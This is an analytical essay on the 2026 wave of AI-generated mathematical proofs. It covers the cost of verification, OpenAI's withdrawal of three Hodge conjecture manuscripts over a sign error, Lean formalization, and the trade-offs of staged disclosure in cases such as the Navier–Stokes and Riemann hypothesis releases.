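| 200 | 83,800 | 49.3 |

Wilton's estimate is a rough test of the assumption. He cared about at least 13 of the problems and expected to need months to check and digest all the proofs. Three months of full-time work would be about 425 hours, or 33 hours per problem. The release has nearly two manuscripts per problem on average, so this comes to about 17 hours per manuscript, or 34 if he needed six months. For the hardest papers even 200 hours may be too few, since Nick Katz spent most of two months on his share of Wiles's manuscript, with a colleague's help.

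Most of the checking would fall to specialists in each subject. The total would come to little more than an hour each if divided equally among the more than 7,000 people who signed the Fields medalists' declaration in September, but most of them could not check most of the papers. Xiaolei Wu, writing in the same collection as Wilton, found almost all the major open problems of his field in the group theory section. If a subject has 20 manuscripts and only four people who can judge them, each of the four has 100 hours of reading at the 20-hour rate.

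Checking a proof does not clearly cost more than producing one. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000, while reading one manuscript for 20 hours at an assumed $75 an hour costs $1,500. But OpenAI also paid for failed attempts, and made nearly 11 attempts for each result. If failures cost as much as successes, each result cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000 to produce, not counting the cost of training the model. Checking is harder to scale mostly because specialists take many years to train, while a company can run thousands of attempts at once.

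On these assumptions, paying experts to read all 419 manuscripts would cost about $630,000. OpenAI could have covered this, although the experts would still not have been available on the same day. The workshops it promised may cover part of the cost. Until such funding arrives, universities are paying for the checking through the salaries of the mathematicians who do it.

### What unread claims do to other people's work

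An unchecked proof can also harm people who never read it. Suppose a doctoral student has spent two years on a problem and OpenAI posts a proof that is 90% likely to be correct. If the student carries on, they have at most a 10% chance of being first to prove the theorem. Checking the proof could take weeks and would bring little credit. The student may reasonably choose another problem, and if everyone else does the same, a wrong proof can go unnoticed. Jaffe and Quinn thought that incomplete proofs by famous mathematicians created dead areas in this way.

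Releasing many claims together makes this worse because the student's alternative problems may also be on the list. Wilton called open problems a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, and that gives them long-term goals and a way to measure progress. He said the sudden release was a good way to destroy the mathematical community, if that was what the company wanted. His objection applies to correct proofs too, since verifying a solution would end the student's uncertainty but still leave them without the problem.

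There is good evidence that young mathematicians are worried about AI. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, and about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before October 6, so the survey cannot measure the effect of this release, and it does not separate the effect of unread proofs from AI's wider effect on jobs. Henry Bradford, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, feared that talented young people would no longer have enough reason to spend years learning the subject.

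### Whether mathematicians can ignore the papers

One reply to the objection about the work of checking is that nobody has to read the proofs. The Association for Human Mathematics had complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and called the release "a demonstration of power". In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) answered by imagining the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had wanted his strange new identities. Mathematicians do not normally need permission to solve a problem, and there is no good reason to require it of a company.

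Being free to ignore a paper mostly helps people in other fields. Anyone working on the problem needs to know whether the proof is right before deciding what to do next, and anyone refereeing a later paper that relied on it would need to know too. The Ramanujan comparison also leaves out the number of results. Hardy was dealing with one correspondent, whom he could question and later worked with in Cambridge.

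Labeled results can help even before anyone has checked them. Researchers who see a claim that a conjecture is false can look for a counterexample, and they may be able to use a sketched method on another problem. Tim Santens, who had considered the theorem about the zeta function "complete science fiction", thought mathematics would have to change completely now that such models existed. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said one of the proofs would have earned a human author "an instant Fields Medal". These reactions came within days, so they are better evidence of the results' importance than of their correctness.

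Aaronson expected that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 groups of papers could do many new things with them. He also wanted mathematicians to press the companies to behave better, so he did not think enthusiasm for the results was a reason to accept how OpenAI released them.

Withholding the proofs would also have wasted some mathematicians' time. Suppose that each of the 372 problems has one mathematician spending a tenth of their time on it. Together they do the work of about 37 full-time researchers, so each month of delay puts about three working years into questions that OpenAI may already have answered. Two months would use more time than checking all 419 manuscripts at 20 hours each. Some of that research would still produce useful methods, and some of OpenAI's answers may be wrong, so the comparison overstates the loss. It is still a strong reason not to keep the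 solutions secret until people have read them all, but a much weaker reason not to wait a week to add prompts and references.

### How far formalization reduces the burden

Checking the proofs for correctness would take much less time if OpenAI finished formalizing them. If an expert needs one hour to confirm a formal statement and 20 hours to check a written proof, then 300 formal proofs and 419 written ones would take 8,680 hours. Formal proofs of all 719 would take 719 hours, over 90% less. OpenAI has promised to add formalizations as it obtains them, so the time needed to check the release should fall.

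An hour will not always be enough. Xena gives the example of a separate formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups. A reader would have to examine about 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm its statement. Large proofs can also be difficult to run. When Anthropic asked the post's author to check its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

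Hurried formalization could create further work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but worry about calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible. They expect bad formalization to waste resources at best, and more likely to cause lasting damage. Their warning is about the quality of the formal library, not the reliability of Lean's check of a particular theorem.

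The prospect of easier formalization also weakens the case for releasing the proofs when OpenAI did. If the company could soon formalize most of the remaining proofs, it had less reason to ask mathematicians to read them first. It could have published the finished formal proofs at once and the others after a short delay, or released everything with a clear date for the missing checks. Releasing a paper with a warning was easier to defend if formalizing it was going to take many months.

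Formal proofs, such as Lean files, do much less to reduce the time people need to understand the mathematics. Nicholas Williams, another of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, expected people to need a while to digest the papers. Specialists who already know the ideas may understand them sooner. Roman Sauer was stunned to recognize one of his own techniques in the solutions to both problem 207 and problem 335, which he considered as different as two problems could be. The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He could connect the new proofs to mathematics he already understood.

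## Correcting, withdrawing and retracting a proof

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after it released them because of a sign error. Authors and journals can respond to such a mistake in several ways, which differ in how much of the record they leave for readers.

### Four ways to respond to an error

Authors can correct a preprint by posting a new version, or withdraw it if they no longer stand by it. A retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should not rely on a paper it has published. People who made a claim on social media can delete the post.

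| Act | Who can do it | What stays visible | How readers learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | The authors | On arXiv, every earlier version | The preprint's page displays the newest version |
| Withdrawal | The authors | On arXiv, the earlier text | A notice with a reason replaces the text |
| Retraction | The journal, sometimes at the authors' request | Normally the article, with a label | The journal publishes a notice and links it to the article |
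| Deletion of a post | Whoever controls the account | Only copies that other people made | They may not, unless the author posts a correction |

News reports sometimes confuse correction, withdrawal and retraction. Particle.news wrote in a headline that OpenAI had retracted its claims about Erdős problems, when its staff had deleted or revised their posts.

If the authors can repair the proof or still prove a weaker theorem, a new version is enough. They should say what they changed, because a reader who remembers the old statement may not notice an added condition. If they can do neither, they should withdraw the paper.

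A withdrawal from 2002 shows how arXiv handles a proof that its author could not repair. On November 8, *Algebraicity of cyclotomic Weil Hodge cycles* (Terasoma, 2002) claimed to prove part of the Hodge conjecture, which is also the subject of OpenAI's three withdrawn papers. Ten days later Terasoma replaced the abstract with "Please forget our result!!" and apologized for a fatal mistake. The preprint's main page now offers no PDF, but anyone can still open the original version, below a notice that the author has withdrawn a newer one. Mathematicians working on the same problem can therefore see what Terasoma tried and avoid repeating it.

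Journals can retract a paper even if its authors object. Many follow guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, an organization of editors and publishers that advises retraction when there is clear evidence that a paper's findings are unreliable, whether because of misconduct or honest error. The purpose is to correct the literature, not to punish the authors. Under the guidelines, the retraction notice should state who is retracting the paper and why. A correction is enough if only a small part of the paper is wrong.

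The reason for a retraction matters to the authors' reputations because readers may assume misconduct. In *Downstream retraction of preprinted research in the life and medical sciences*, Avissar-Whiting (2022) classified 20 of 30 retracted biomedical articles as involving misconduct. Only eight were retracted for errors, contamination or unreliable results without misconduct. A mathematician who missed a gap in a proof has good reason to want that explained in the retraction notice.

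### The manuscripts OpenAI withdrew

No journal had published OpenAI's manuscripts, so there was nothing for a journal to retract. The company withdrew these three from its GitHub repository:

- *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, dated September 18
- *Algebraicity of Kuga–Satake correspondences for K3 surfaces*, dated October 3
- *The rational Hodge conjecture for products of K3 surfaces*, dated October 4

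OpenAI announced that the error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The manuscript with the invalid argument was probably the eightfolds paper, which has the earliest date and was the subject of an online post by Nathan Humphrey, apparently the first to report the error to OpenAI.

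On November 25, the specialists Lekili and Sheridan (2026) published the fullest account of the mistake, *Rigidity, flexibility, and a sign error*. They credited Humphrey and found that all three proofs had broken down at the same point.

OpenAI recorded the withdrawals in the repository's history file and attached an explanation of the gap to each withdrawn paper, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, in which it repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and updated a citation.

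GitHub stores earlier versions of a repository, and Lekili and Sheridan link to one that contains the withdrawn texts. This record is less secure than arXiv's because a repository's owner can delete it.

### Where the sign error lay

The Hodge conjecture concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations in complex numbers. Such a shape contains smaller ones, defined by further equations. Topologists assign each smaller shape a class, which describes how it sits inside the larger one. Bending the smaller shape slightly does not change its class. All of these classes satisfy a certain condition from calculus. The conjecture is that every class with rational coefficients that satisfies this condition comes from a combination of these smaller shapes.

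OpenAI's model looked for the smaller shapes indirectly, using mirror symmetry, a theory that pairs a shape with a different kind of space, called its mirror, and translates questions about one into questions about the other. In the mirror, the model needed a Lagrangian, a surface of half the mirror's dimension on which a particular way of measuring area always gives zero. The surface may cross itself, but it corresponds to something in the original shape only if it is unobstructed. Each disc in the mirror whose edge lies on the surface contributes a term to an equation, and the surface is unobstructed if some adjustment makes all the terms cancel.

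The places where the surface crosses itself can prevent this. Each crossing has two whole-number degrees, either both even or both odd. A crossing can cause a problem only if one of its degrees is 2, so the model looked for a surface with only crossings whose degrees are odd.

To get one, it relied on a 2013 theorem by Tobias Ekholm, Yakov Eliashberg, Emmy Murphy and Ivan Smith, who showed how to deform a Lagrangian to remove most of its crossings. The deformation cannot change the signed count, in which even and odd crossings have opposite signs, and the theorem specifies how many crossings remain for a given count.

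Suppose each even crossing counts as +1 and each odd one as −1, and the total is −5. (In some dimensions the signs are reversed, but the argument is the same.) The model interpreted the theorem as allowing it to reduce the surface to five crossings, all odd. But the 2013 paper uses the opposite sign convention, under which this total is +5. For that case the theorem leaves seven crossings, six odd and one even. Checking the total doesn't reveal the mistake, because six odd crossings and one even crossing also add up to −5 under the first convention.

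The even crossing comes from the deformation method. Ekholm and colleagues first insert a small standard piece into the surface, which makes the rest flexible enough to remove other crossings. That piece always contains a crossing of degree 2, the kind the model had to avoid. In the eightfolds paper, the model went further and tried to remove every crossing by a kind of surgery, but the surgery also required all of them to be odd.

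A proof can fail while its conclusion holds, so Lekili and Sheridan then asked whether the remaining crossing does any harm. They found that this crossing always has a tiny disc, whose term can be cancelled only by discs of the same area. If the inserted piece is small enough, every disc that extends beyond it has a larger area, so nothing can cancel the term and the surface is obstructed. For larger pieces, they saw no reason to expect a cancellation but did not rule one out. The method therefore typically produces surfaces that cannot be used for this purpose.

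The 2013 theorem is correct, and its authors use their convention consistently, but they never say that it is the opposite of the standard one. Readers have to work this out from a formula or the proof. A human author could have made the same mistake, and formalizing only the new argument might not have caught it. Tao's compromise lets authors take earlier theorems as axioms. If someone had entered this one with the wrong sign, Lean would have accepted what followed from it.

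Several experts had doubted the proofs before OpenAI withdrew them. In this field, mathematicians distinguish flexible problems, which they can solve by freely deforming a surface, from rigid ones, which they cannot. Unobstructed Lagrangians are generally rigid, so it was suspicious that the model had constructed them by flexible methods. Thurston described this kind of judgment when he wrote that mathematicians are good at sensing where a proof's ideas are weak. Such judgment is only a guide, since Lekili and Sheridan point out that the 2013 theorem had also contradicted experts' expectations.

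Seven weeks after the withdrawal, they still described constructing unobstructed Lagrangians as the key difficulty, so the proofs had not been repaired. They did not evaluate the other parts of the three papers. The theorems may still be true, because the failure of one method is not evidence against the Hodge conjecture.

### How an error spreads to other papers

One mistake led to all three withdrawals. Papers that use the same construction also share any errors in it, so three papers by the same model with related conclusions may provide little more evidence than one.

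Other results on the Hodge conjecture from the October release were not withdrawn. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, describes a proof of the conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication, which are unusually symmetric shapes. This proof does not cite the withdrawn eightfolds paper, so the error in that paper is no direct reason to doubt the proof.

An error in this surviving proof could do more damage than the one OpenAI found, because other papers in the same group use its result. Combined with earlier theorems by James Milne, the result would also settle the long-standing Tate conjecture for abelian varieties over finite fields. The proof has not been formalized, and according to the survey, three of its ingredients require consistent sign conventions. A specialist might sensibly check those ingredients first, although none of this means that the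 proof is wrong.

A record of dependencies would show which papers need to be rechecked after a withdrawal. Suppose two papers use a withdrawn theorem, and a different three papers rely on each of those two. Eight papers are in doubt, but only two cite the withdrawn paper. If authors had listed the theorems their proofs need, a program could find all eight immediately. The list would have to separate necessary theorems from background references, or the program would flag many papers that the withdrawal does not affect.

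The record should also cover theorems from outside the release. All three withdrawn papers relied on the 2013 theorem or on variations of it that the model proved for the spaces it was using. After Humphrey found the mistake in one paper, a search for that theorem could have led to the other two, even if the papers didn't cite each other.

A formal proof automatically records much of what it depends on, because each theorem in Lean refers by name to the ones it uses. If someone corrects the statement of an early theorem, Lean rejects any later proof that the correction breaks. For written proofs, authors or models have to compile a list of dependencies. A model could quickly draft one from the citations, and an expert could check the entries for the most important results.

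### Whether readers hear about a withdrawal

A notice helps only if it reaches the people who use the result. The best figures on this come from biomedicine, where Avissar-Whiting checked journal articles that had first appeared as preprints on Research Square, bioRxiv and medRxiv against a database of retractions. She found 30 retracted articles. Only 11 of the corresponding preprints (37%) clearly indicated the retraction, and the servers had marked five of them as withdrawn. A reader who found one of the other 19 preprints could have relied on it without knowing that a journal had retracted the article.

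These figures may even be optimistic, because Avissar-Whiting could study only preprints that the servers had linked to a journal article. Without that link, servers are less likely to find out about a retraction. They often leave it to authors to report retractions, but authors who dispute a retraction or have stopped answering emails are unlikely to do so.

The study covers a different field and a somewhat different problem, because it concerns retractions that the preprint server has to learn about from a journal, whereas authors withdraw an arXiv preprint on the page where readers find it. It also measured whether preprints carried notices, not whether people who had cited them knew about the retraction. Still, its main lesson, that a notice in one place does not automatically reach copies elsewhere, probably applies to mathematics too.

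Within a day of OpenAI's release, people began making their own guides to it. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, lists the results in computer science and related subjects as of October 7 and includes the company's warning about results without formal proofs. Because it links to the papers on GitHub instead of copying them, readers can find later changes that would be missing from a PDF saved on the first day.

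### Whether OpenAI should have checked first

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company welcomed feedback from mathematicians, tried to correct errors promptly, and withdrew papers it could not repair. 金融界 reports that the spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. The comparison is fair on speed. Terasoma took ten days to withdraw a claim about the same conjecture, and Wiles waited more than two months to acknowledge publicly the gap in his proof.

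The release also produced some useful mathematics. Ludmil Katzarkov had proposed in 2009 that mirror symmetry might prove cases of the Hodge conjecture, and others had pursued the idea without success. Lekili and Sheridan think it is still worth pursuing. If someone can construct the surfaces, they think the withdrawn papers may be a guide to the other technical problems. Lekili and Sheridan also clarified the sign convention in the 2013 paper, which may save other people from the same mistake.

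The other view is that if outsiders could find the error in a day, OpenAI could have found it before the release. It had 18 days between the date on the eightfolds paper and October 6. The paper claimed to prove cases of a Millennium Prize problem, and specialists doubted a central step for reasons they could explain without reading every page. An email to two or three of them could well have prevented the withdrawal.

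Even so, a day of private checking might not have been enough for the whole release. On October 6 any expert could choose which papers to read, while a company checking privately has to guess whom to ask, and the person it picks may be busy. This difficulty makes it unreasonable to expect OpenAI to have found every such error in 722 manuscripts, but it is a poor excuse for not consulting specialists about its most important claims.

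OpenAI soon changed its approach. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* that when OpenAI announced its next results on October 26, it had already handed the work to expert "shepherds" to complete.

Because the withdrawal came so quickly, the error rate may also look lower than it is. Three manuscripts out of 722 is 0.4%, or 0.7% excluding the 300 results that OpenAI said it had formalized. But both figures include only errors that someone found within a day and that OpenAI could not repair. If readers had examined a typical tenth of the manuscripts closely enough to find such errors, the whole release would be expected to contain about 30, or 4%. The manuscripts they examined were probably not typical, because experts tend to start with the most famous problems and the most doubtful claims. The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake. One day's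 count is therefore too little evidence for either a low or a high estimate.

### What a company owes after an error

A company that publicizes a claim should publicize the withdrawal in the same places. Millions of people saw OpenAI's post about the October results, but few are likely to open a history file on GitHub. A correction rarely attracts as much attention as the original news, but the company can at least add it to the original announcement, where later readers will see it. Deleting the announcement would be worse, because people who remembered the claim and came back to check it would find no correction.

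The notice should explain the error precisely enough for a specialist to confirm it. Many arXiv notices mention only "some mistakes", so readers can't judge whether the idea is worth another attempt. OpenAI did better by attaching an explanation to each withdrawn paper, but two outside experts still had to explain in full why the method usually fails. AGMAI's recommendations would have the company help pay for that work.

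The person who found the error deserves credit by name in the notice. Edward Nelson thanked Tao when he withdrew his claim about arithmetic, and Lekili and Sheridan cite Humphrey's post the same way they cite published papers. Such credit would give mathematicians a reason to check AI-generated proofs. A company could also pay for confirmed errors, as software companies do for reports of security flaws.

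Finally, the company should look for the same mistake in its other papers and warn anyone who has built on the withdrawn result. It can do this better than any reader because it has the model, all the manuscripts and the working notes. The model could list every place where a proof takes a sign from a cited theorem, and a person could then compare each one with the source.

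## Releasing a result in stages

Staged disclosure means planning in advance to release a result in steps. A company could show a proof to a few specialists, finish a formal version and only then post everything, which would leave it with fewer errors to correct in public. The plan has to account for other people working on the same problem, who may waste time if the company waits or be beaten to the result if it publishes early.

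### Five options and a doctoral student

Suppose a company's model proves a conjecture, and a doctoral student who has worked on it for two years knows nothing about this. The company has five main options:

| Option | What the public learns | What it means for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | May finish first, or may spend years on a solved problem |
| Announcing only that a proof exists | Somebody has solved the problem | Has a reason to stop, but nothing to read |
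| Confidential expert reading | Nothing, unless someone talks | The same as silence, with a better paper at the end |
| Posting with a status label | The argument and how far anyone has checked it | Can study the proof, but has to decide whether to trust it |
| Posting after formalization | The argument and near-certainty that the theorem is true | Can stop or build on the result at once, if the wait was short |

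A company that stays silent about a result helps a student who has nearly finished proving it. If the student needs two more months and the company waits three, the student can publish first and graduate. But a student who needs two more years loses three months by not knowing about the result. The company usually can't tell which student it is affecting, because it doesn't know who is working on what.

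The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protested against an October 2026 event at Caltech where Anthropic and OpenAI were to supply $2 million in AI credits for participants to work on open problems. According to the letter, mathematicians "take care not to scoop other mathematicians at the last mile", but AI companies do not. This custom works because mathematicians hear who is close to a proof from colleagues and at conferences. A company that tries thousands of problems at once will not find this out unless it asks.

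Announcing only that a proof exists is usually the worst option for the student, who loses most of the hope of being first and gets nothing in return. Competitors also learn that the problem is within reach. Willison compared this with computer security, where Anil Madhavapeddy had observed that a rumor of a software flaw is now enough for someone to find it with AI agents. A rival laboratory can likewise respond to a rumor about a theorem by spending millions of dollars on computing, which the student cannot afford.

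Having specialists read a proof in confidence improves it without alerting competitors. This worked for the 3SUM paper, which Anthropic showed to two specialists in September and which appeared in October. But the best readers are often working on the problem themselves or supervising someone who is. A supervisor who has signed a confidentiality agreement may have to let a student continue a thesis that the company's result has already superseded. The company could avoid this by keeping the confidentiality period short and allowing readers to advise their own students to change direction.

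Posting a proof immediately, labeled as unverified, gets the argument to a student soonest, but the student then has to decide whether to believe it. Formalizing the proof first spares them that decision, and may now take less than a day for a company with a strong model if Lean's library covers the subject well.

### Unit distance and the August results

OpenAI's unit distance result is the clearest case of outside experts reading a proof early. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and OpenAI's model showed that the number can grow faster than he had conjectured. OpenAI announced the result on May 20, 2026, and released a paper. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The experts OpenAI asked for a companion paper must have seen the argument before the announcement or very soon after it.

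The unit distance disproof now has a formal proof too. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, lists a version that uses only the three standard axioms, and a separate project has checked it with Comparator. The package includes a transcription of the written proof, so the formal version probably came later. When the disproof was announced, readers relied mainly on named people who had read the argument.

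By August, OpenAI was formalizing results before it released them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's account, in which the model found the proofs, people used it to prepare manuscripts, and it then formalized each result. Formalizing the theorems did not fix the citations and writing that experts criticized after the August 1 release.

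Anthropic followed a similar order that month with a result about the zeros of the zeta function, a by-product of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says the model's output included a recommendation that a human number theorist check the findings. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work and compared it with earlier research, while a third employee and the model produced a formal proof. The result therefore had human review as well as a machine check, but all the reviewers worked for Anthropic.

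### Navier–Stokes from rumor to release

The Navier–Stokes release involved two groups. One was Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had worked for most of a year on whether the equations of fluid motion allow "blow-up", in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. They described it as a personal project, separate from Alpöge's job at Anthropic. They built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, in which an outside force pushes the fluid toward blow-up. The other group was a team at OpenAI with a new internal model.

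- **August 15:** Buckmaster and Alpöge obtained a blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, using a smooth force. Buckmaster says they verified it in Lean on August 22 and then began turning the model's proof into something readable.
- **September 1:** OpenAI staff heard rumors that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and set their model to work on all the open ones.
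- **September 3:** Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI that the pair had results and would soon post the paper and the formal proof together.
- **September 5:** OpenAI's agents reached a proof for Navier–Stokes, about 88 hours after the first ones started.
- **September 6:** The model GPT-6 Astra finished the formal proof after another 17 hours, and OpenAI contacted the pair.
- **September 7:** Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their results with Lean code, and Buckmaster published a statement about the dispute.
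- **September 8:** OpenAI announced its result to reporters and released the written and formal proofs later that day.

The rumor was partly wrong. OpenAI believed that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes, and learned only on September 6 that they had solved the forced Euler problem. OpenAI says that nearly 100 of its own agents had meanwhile spent about 50 hours solving an Euler problem with no outside force, and that this result persuaded the team to move its resources to Navier–Stokes. Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a model generates. Willison calculated that this would cost $15 million at the public price for GPT-6 Astra. The cost of the internal model is unknown, but OpenAI said the effort cost millions of dollars, according to The Next Web.

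Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about what happened next. Buckmaster says the company took up the problem after news of his work reached it. He found the model's use of a smooth force suspicious because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. He also says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author, and that when Buckmaster said he would go public, he was asked why he would ruin his career. Buckmaster declined an offer for OpenAI to post its result the day after the pair posted theirs, and another for him alone to write the paper presenting OpenAI's result.

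TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* gives Bubeck's account. He says he approached the pair to coordinate their releases and never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says his remark that it "would be simpler" if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic concerned who could write up OpenAI's proof. He apologized for the comment about Buckmaster's career, which he says he withdrew immediately. He also says Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. No independent inquiry has tested either account of these private conversations.

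Using a smooth force is weaker evidence than it may seem. Two of the prize problem's four versions allow such a force, and OpenAI says it gave different versions to separate groups of agents. A model given those two versions would naturally look for a forced blow-up. However, Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's method for the full problem was similar to the one Buckmaster and Alpöge were using, though OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public, but it cannot rule out an indirect effect through de-identified training data. Buckmaster does not claim to know whether OpenAI used his data. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*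 (2026) raised the wider question of whether researchers can safely use an AI lab's tools for unpublished discoveries.

Both sides agree that OpenAI tried the problem because of a rumor, and Altman confirmed that the company was responding to what people were saying online. This is the most important fact for staged disclosure because Buckmaster and Alpöge had chosen to delay their release until they had a readable paper, which gave OpenAI time to act on the rumor.

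An earlier conversation might have avoided the collision. When Buckmaster wrote on September 3, the mathematician at OpenAI replied the same day that any details would help the two groups avoid competing. Buckmaster asked to talk the following week. His caution was reasonable, because naming the problem would have told a much larger competitor what to work on. But OpenAI had known since September 3 that he expected to post soon, and it could have asked to coordinate before its agents finished instead of afterward.

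Both sides checked their theorems despite the rivalry, which mainly hurt the writing. Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the papers, saying that outside pressure had forced them out early and that the pair would have preferred to spend weeks making them readable. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted that they still held back the result that Lean had not finished checking. OpenAI released its proof two days after formalizing it, which left outside experts almost no time to read the 166 pages or test whether the text matched the code.

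The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize, has a much slower procedure. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that a solution must appear in an approved academic outlet, then survive at least two years of scrutiny and win broad acceptance. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. The waiting period protects the institute from rewarding a mistake, but it doesn't slow a company that mainly wants to demonstrate its model.

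The pair continued their research after being overtaken. On November 20, according to Williams, they announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's. They had advantages that most doctoral students lack, including established reputations and the ability to improve on the new theorem within weeks.

### More than 100 solutions without names

On September 21 OpenAI said its new model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics, but the company did not identify them. It said the pace had surprised its own mathematicians and led to discussions about how to inform the field.

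This announcement gave mathematicians an early warning about what the model could do. A department could use that information to decide how to train its students, but a student working on a particular problem learned only that somebody might already have solved it, and had no way to find out whether anyone had. A supervisor could not responsibly advise the student to give up a thesis on that basis, or promise that it was safe to continue.

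Publishing a list of the problems would have helped the student, but every rival laboratory would also have learned which problems were within reach. OpenAI could instead have answered private questions from researchers about whether it had solved a named problem. A rival could have posed as a student, but it would have learned about only one problem at a time, and the company could have limited the number of questions. The uncertainty lasted 15 days, until the October 6 release, which is short enough to excuse the lack of detail. If the company had waited six months, a student could have lost much of an academic year.

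### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and matrix multiplication

In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables so that all the short conditions in a list hold. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Mathematicians already had faster methods, but the hypothesis was that every method's running time grows exponentially with n. The running times of both companies' algorithms grow more slowly than any exponential.

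OpenAI released its refutation on October 26 with a formal proof, and had already brought in experts to help complete the work. Anthropic says its internal model found the core of its algorithm on October 16, so formalizing the result and preparing a paper took well under a month. The companies may have been racing, though the dates alone do not establish that. The releases were so close together that if either company had spent three months on confidential reading, the other would probably have published first.

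Lance Fortnow reported that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. No company could have arranged this by choosing a few confidential readers, because it would have had to guess who would find a simpler proof. For a theorem with a complete formal proof, public release can be the fastest way to get experts to read it. Public release is less suitable for an unformalized proof, since people may spend those days trying to simplify an incorrect one.

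OpenAI released its work on matrix multiplication in two parts. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps, and decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. In October the company published a method with an exponent of about 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that would mean about a third as many steps as with 2.37, ignoring constant factors, which can be enormous. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can have a smaller exponent, along with a formalization of the exact value, 9/4. Andreas Maier reported that outside researchers had by then reproved the October result themselves.

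Splitting the work this way gave specialists a month to absorb the method, but they could also have spent that month looking for an exponent below 9/4, which the November theorem shows is impossible. Whether OpenAI could have spared them that effort depends on when it found the lower bound. If it found the bound in November, it had nothing to disclose in October. If it had the bound in October and was still checking it, it could have helped anyone choosing a research problem by saying that it had evidence against further improvement.

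### The Riemann hypothesis and a draft released in a hurry

Alpöge reversed the usual order on November 20 when he released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis before any readable argument. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his cautious four-page note: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that an attempt to write the proof out had passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A mathematician reading 50 pages a day would need nearly 14 years to finish it.

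Other people finished checking the code on the day it was released, and Sutherland (2026) recorded the progress in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and Lean's kernel had accepted every one by about 18:17. An independently written checker accepted the whole proof at 19:05, after running for 28 minutes, and another did so at 21:19, after just over three minutes.

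Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that he had only just created that last program, con-leche, after AI models became good at finding bugs in proof checkers. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checks on an exported copy of the proof of the hypothesis, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. They also compared the theorem with the statement already in Lean's library, which number theorists had examined long before. After these checks, a month of confidential reading would have given almost no further evidence that the hypothesis is true.

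The release disrupted the staged disclosure of Alessandro Maria Masullo's human-written draft, which claims a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that Brian Conrad had been examining the draft for months. The hope was to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, show the paper to more people and then announce it. Instead, Vakil posted the unfinished draft at 18:18 UTC, at almost the same time as Lean's kernel finished accepting Alpöge's code.

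According to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Conrad said Masullo had two bad options, to disclose an incomplete paper too early or to watch an AI laboratory take the credit. But posting the draft after Alpöge's release could at most show that Masullo's work was independent. It could not make him first, and it exposed the paper to public criticism before he had finished revising it.

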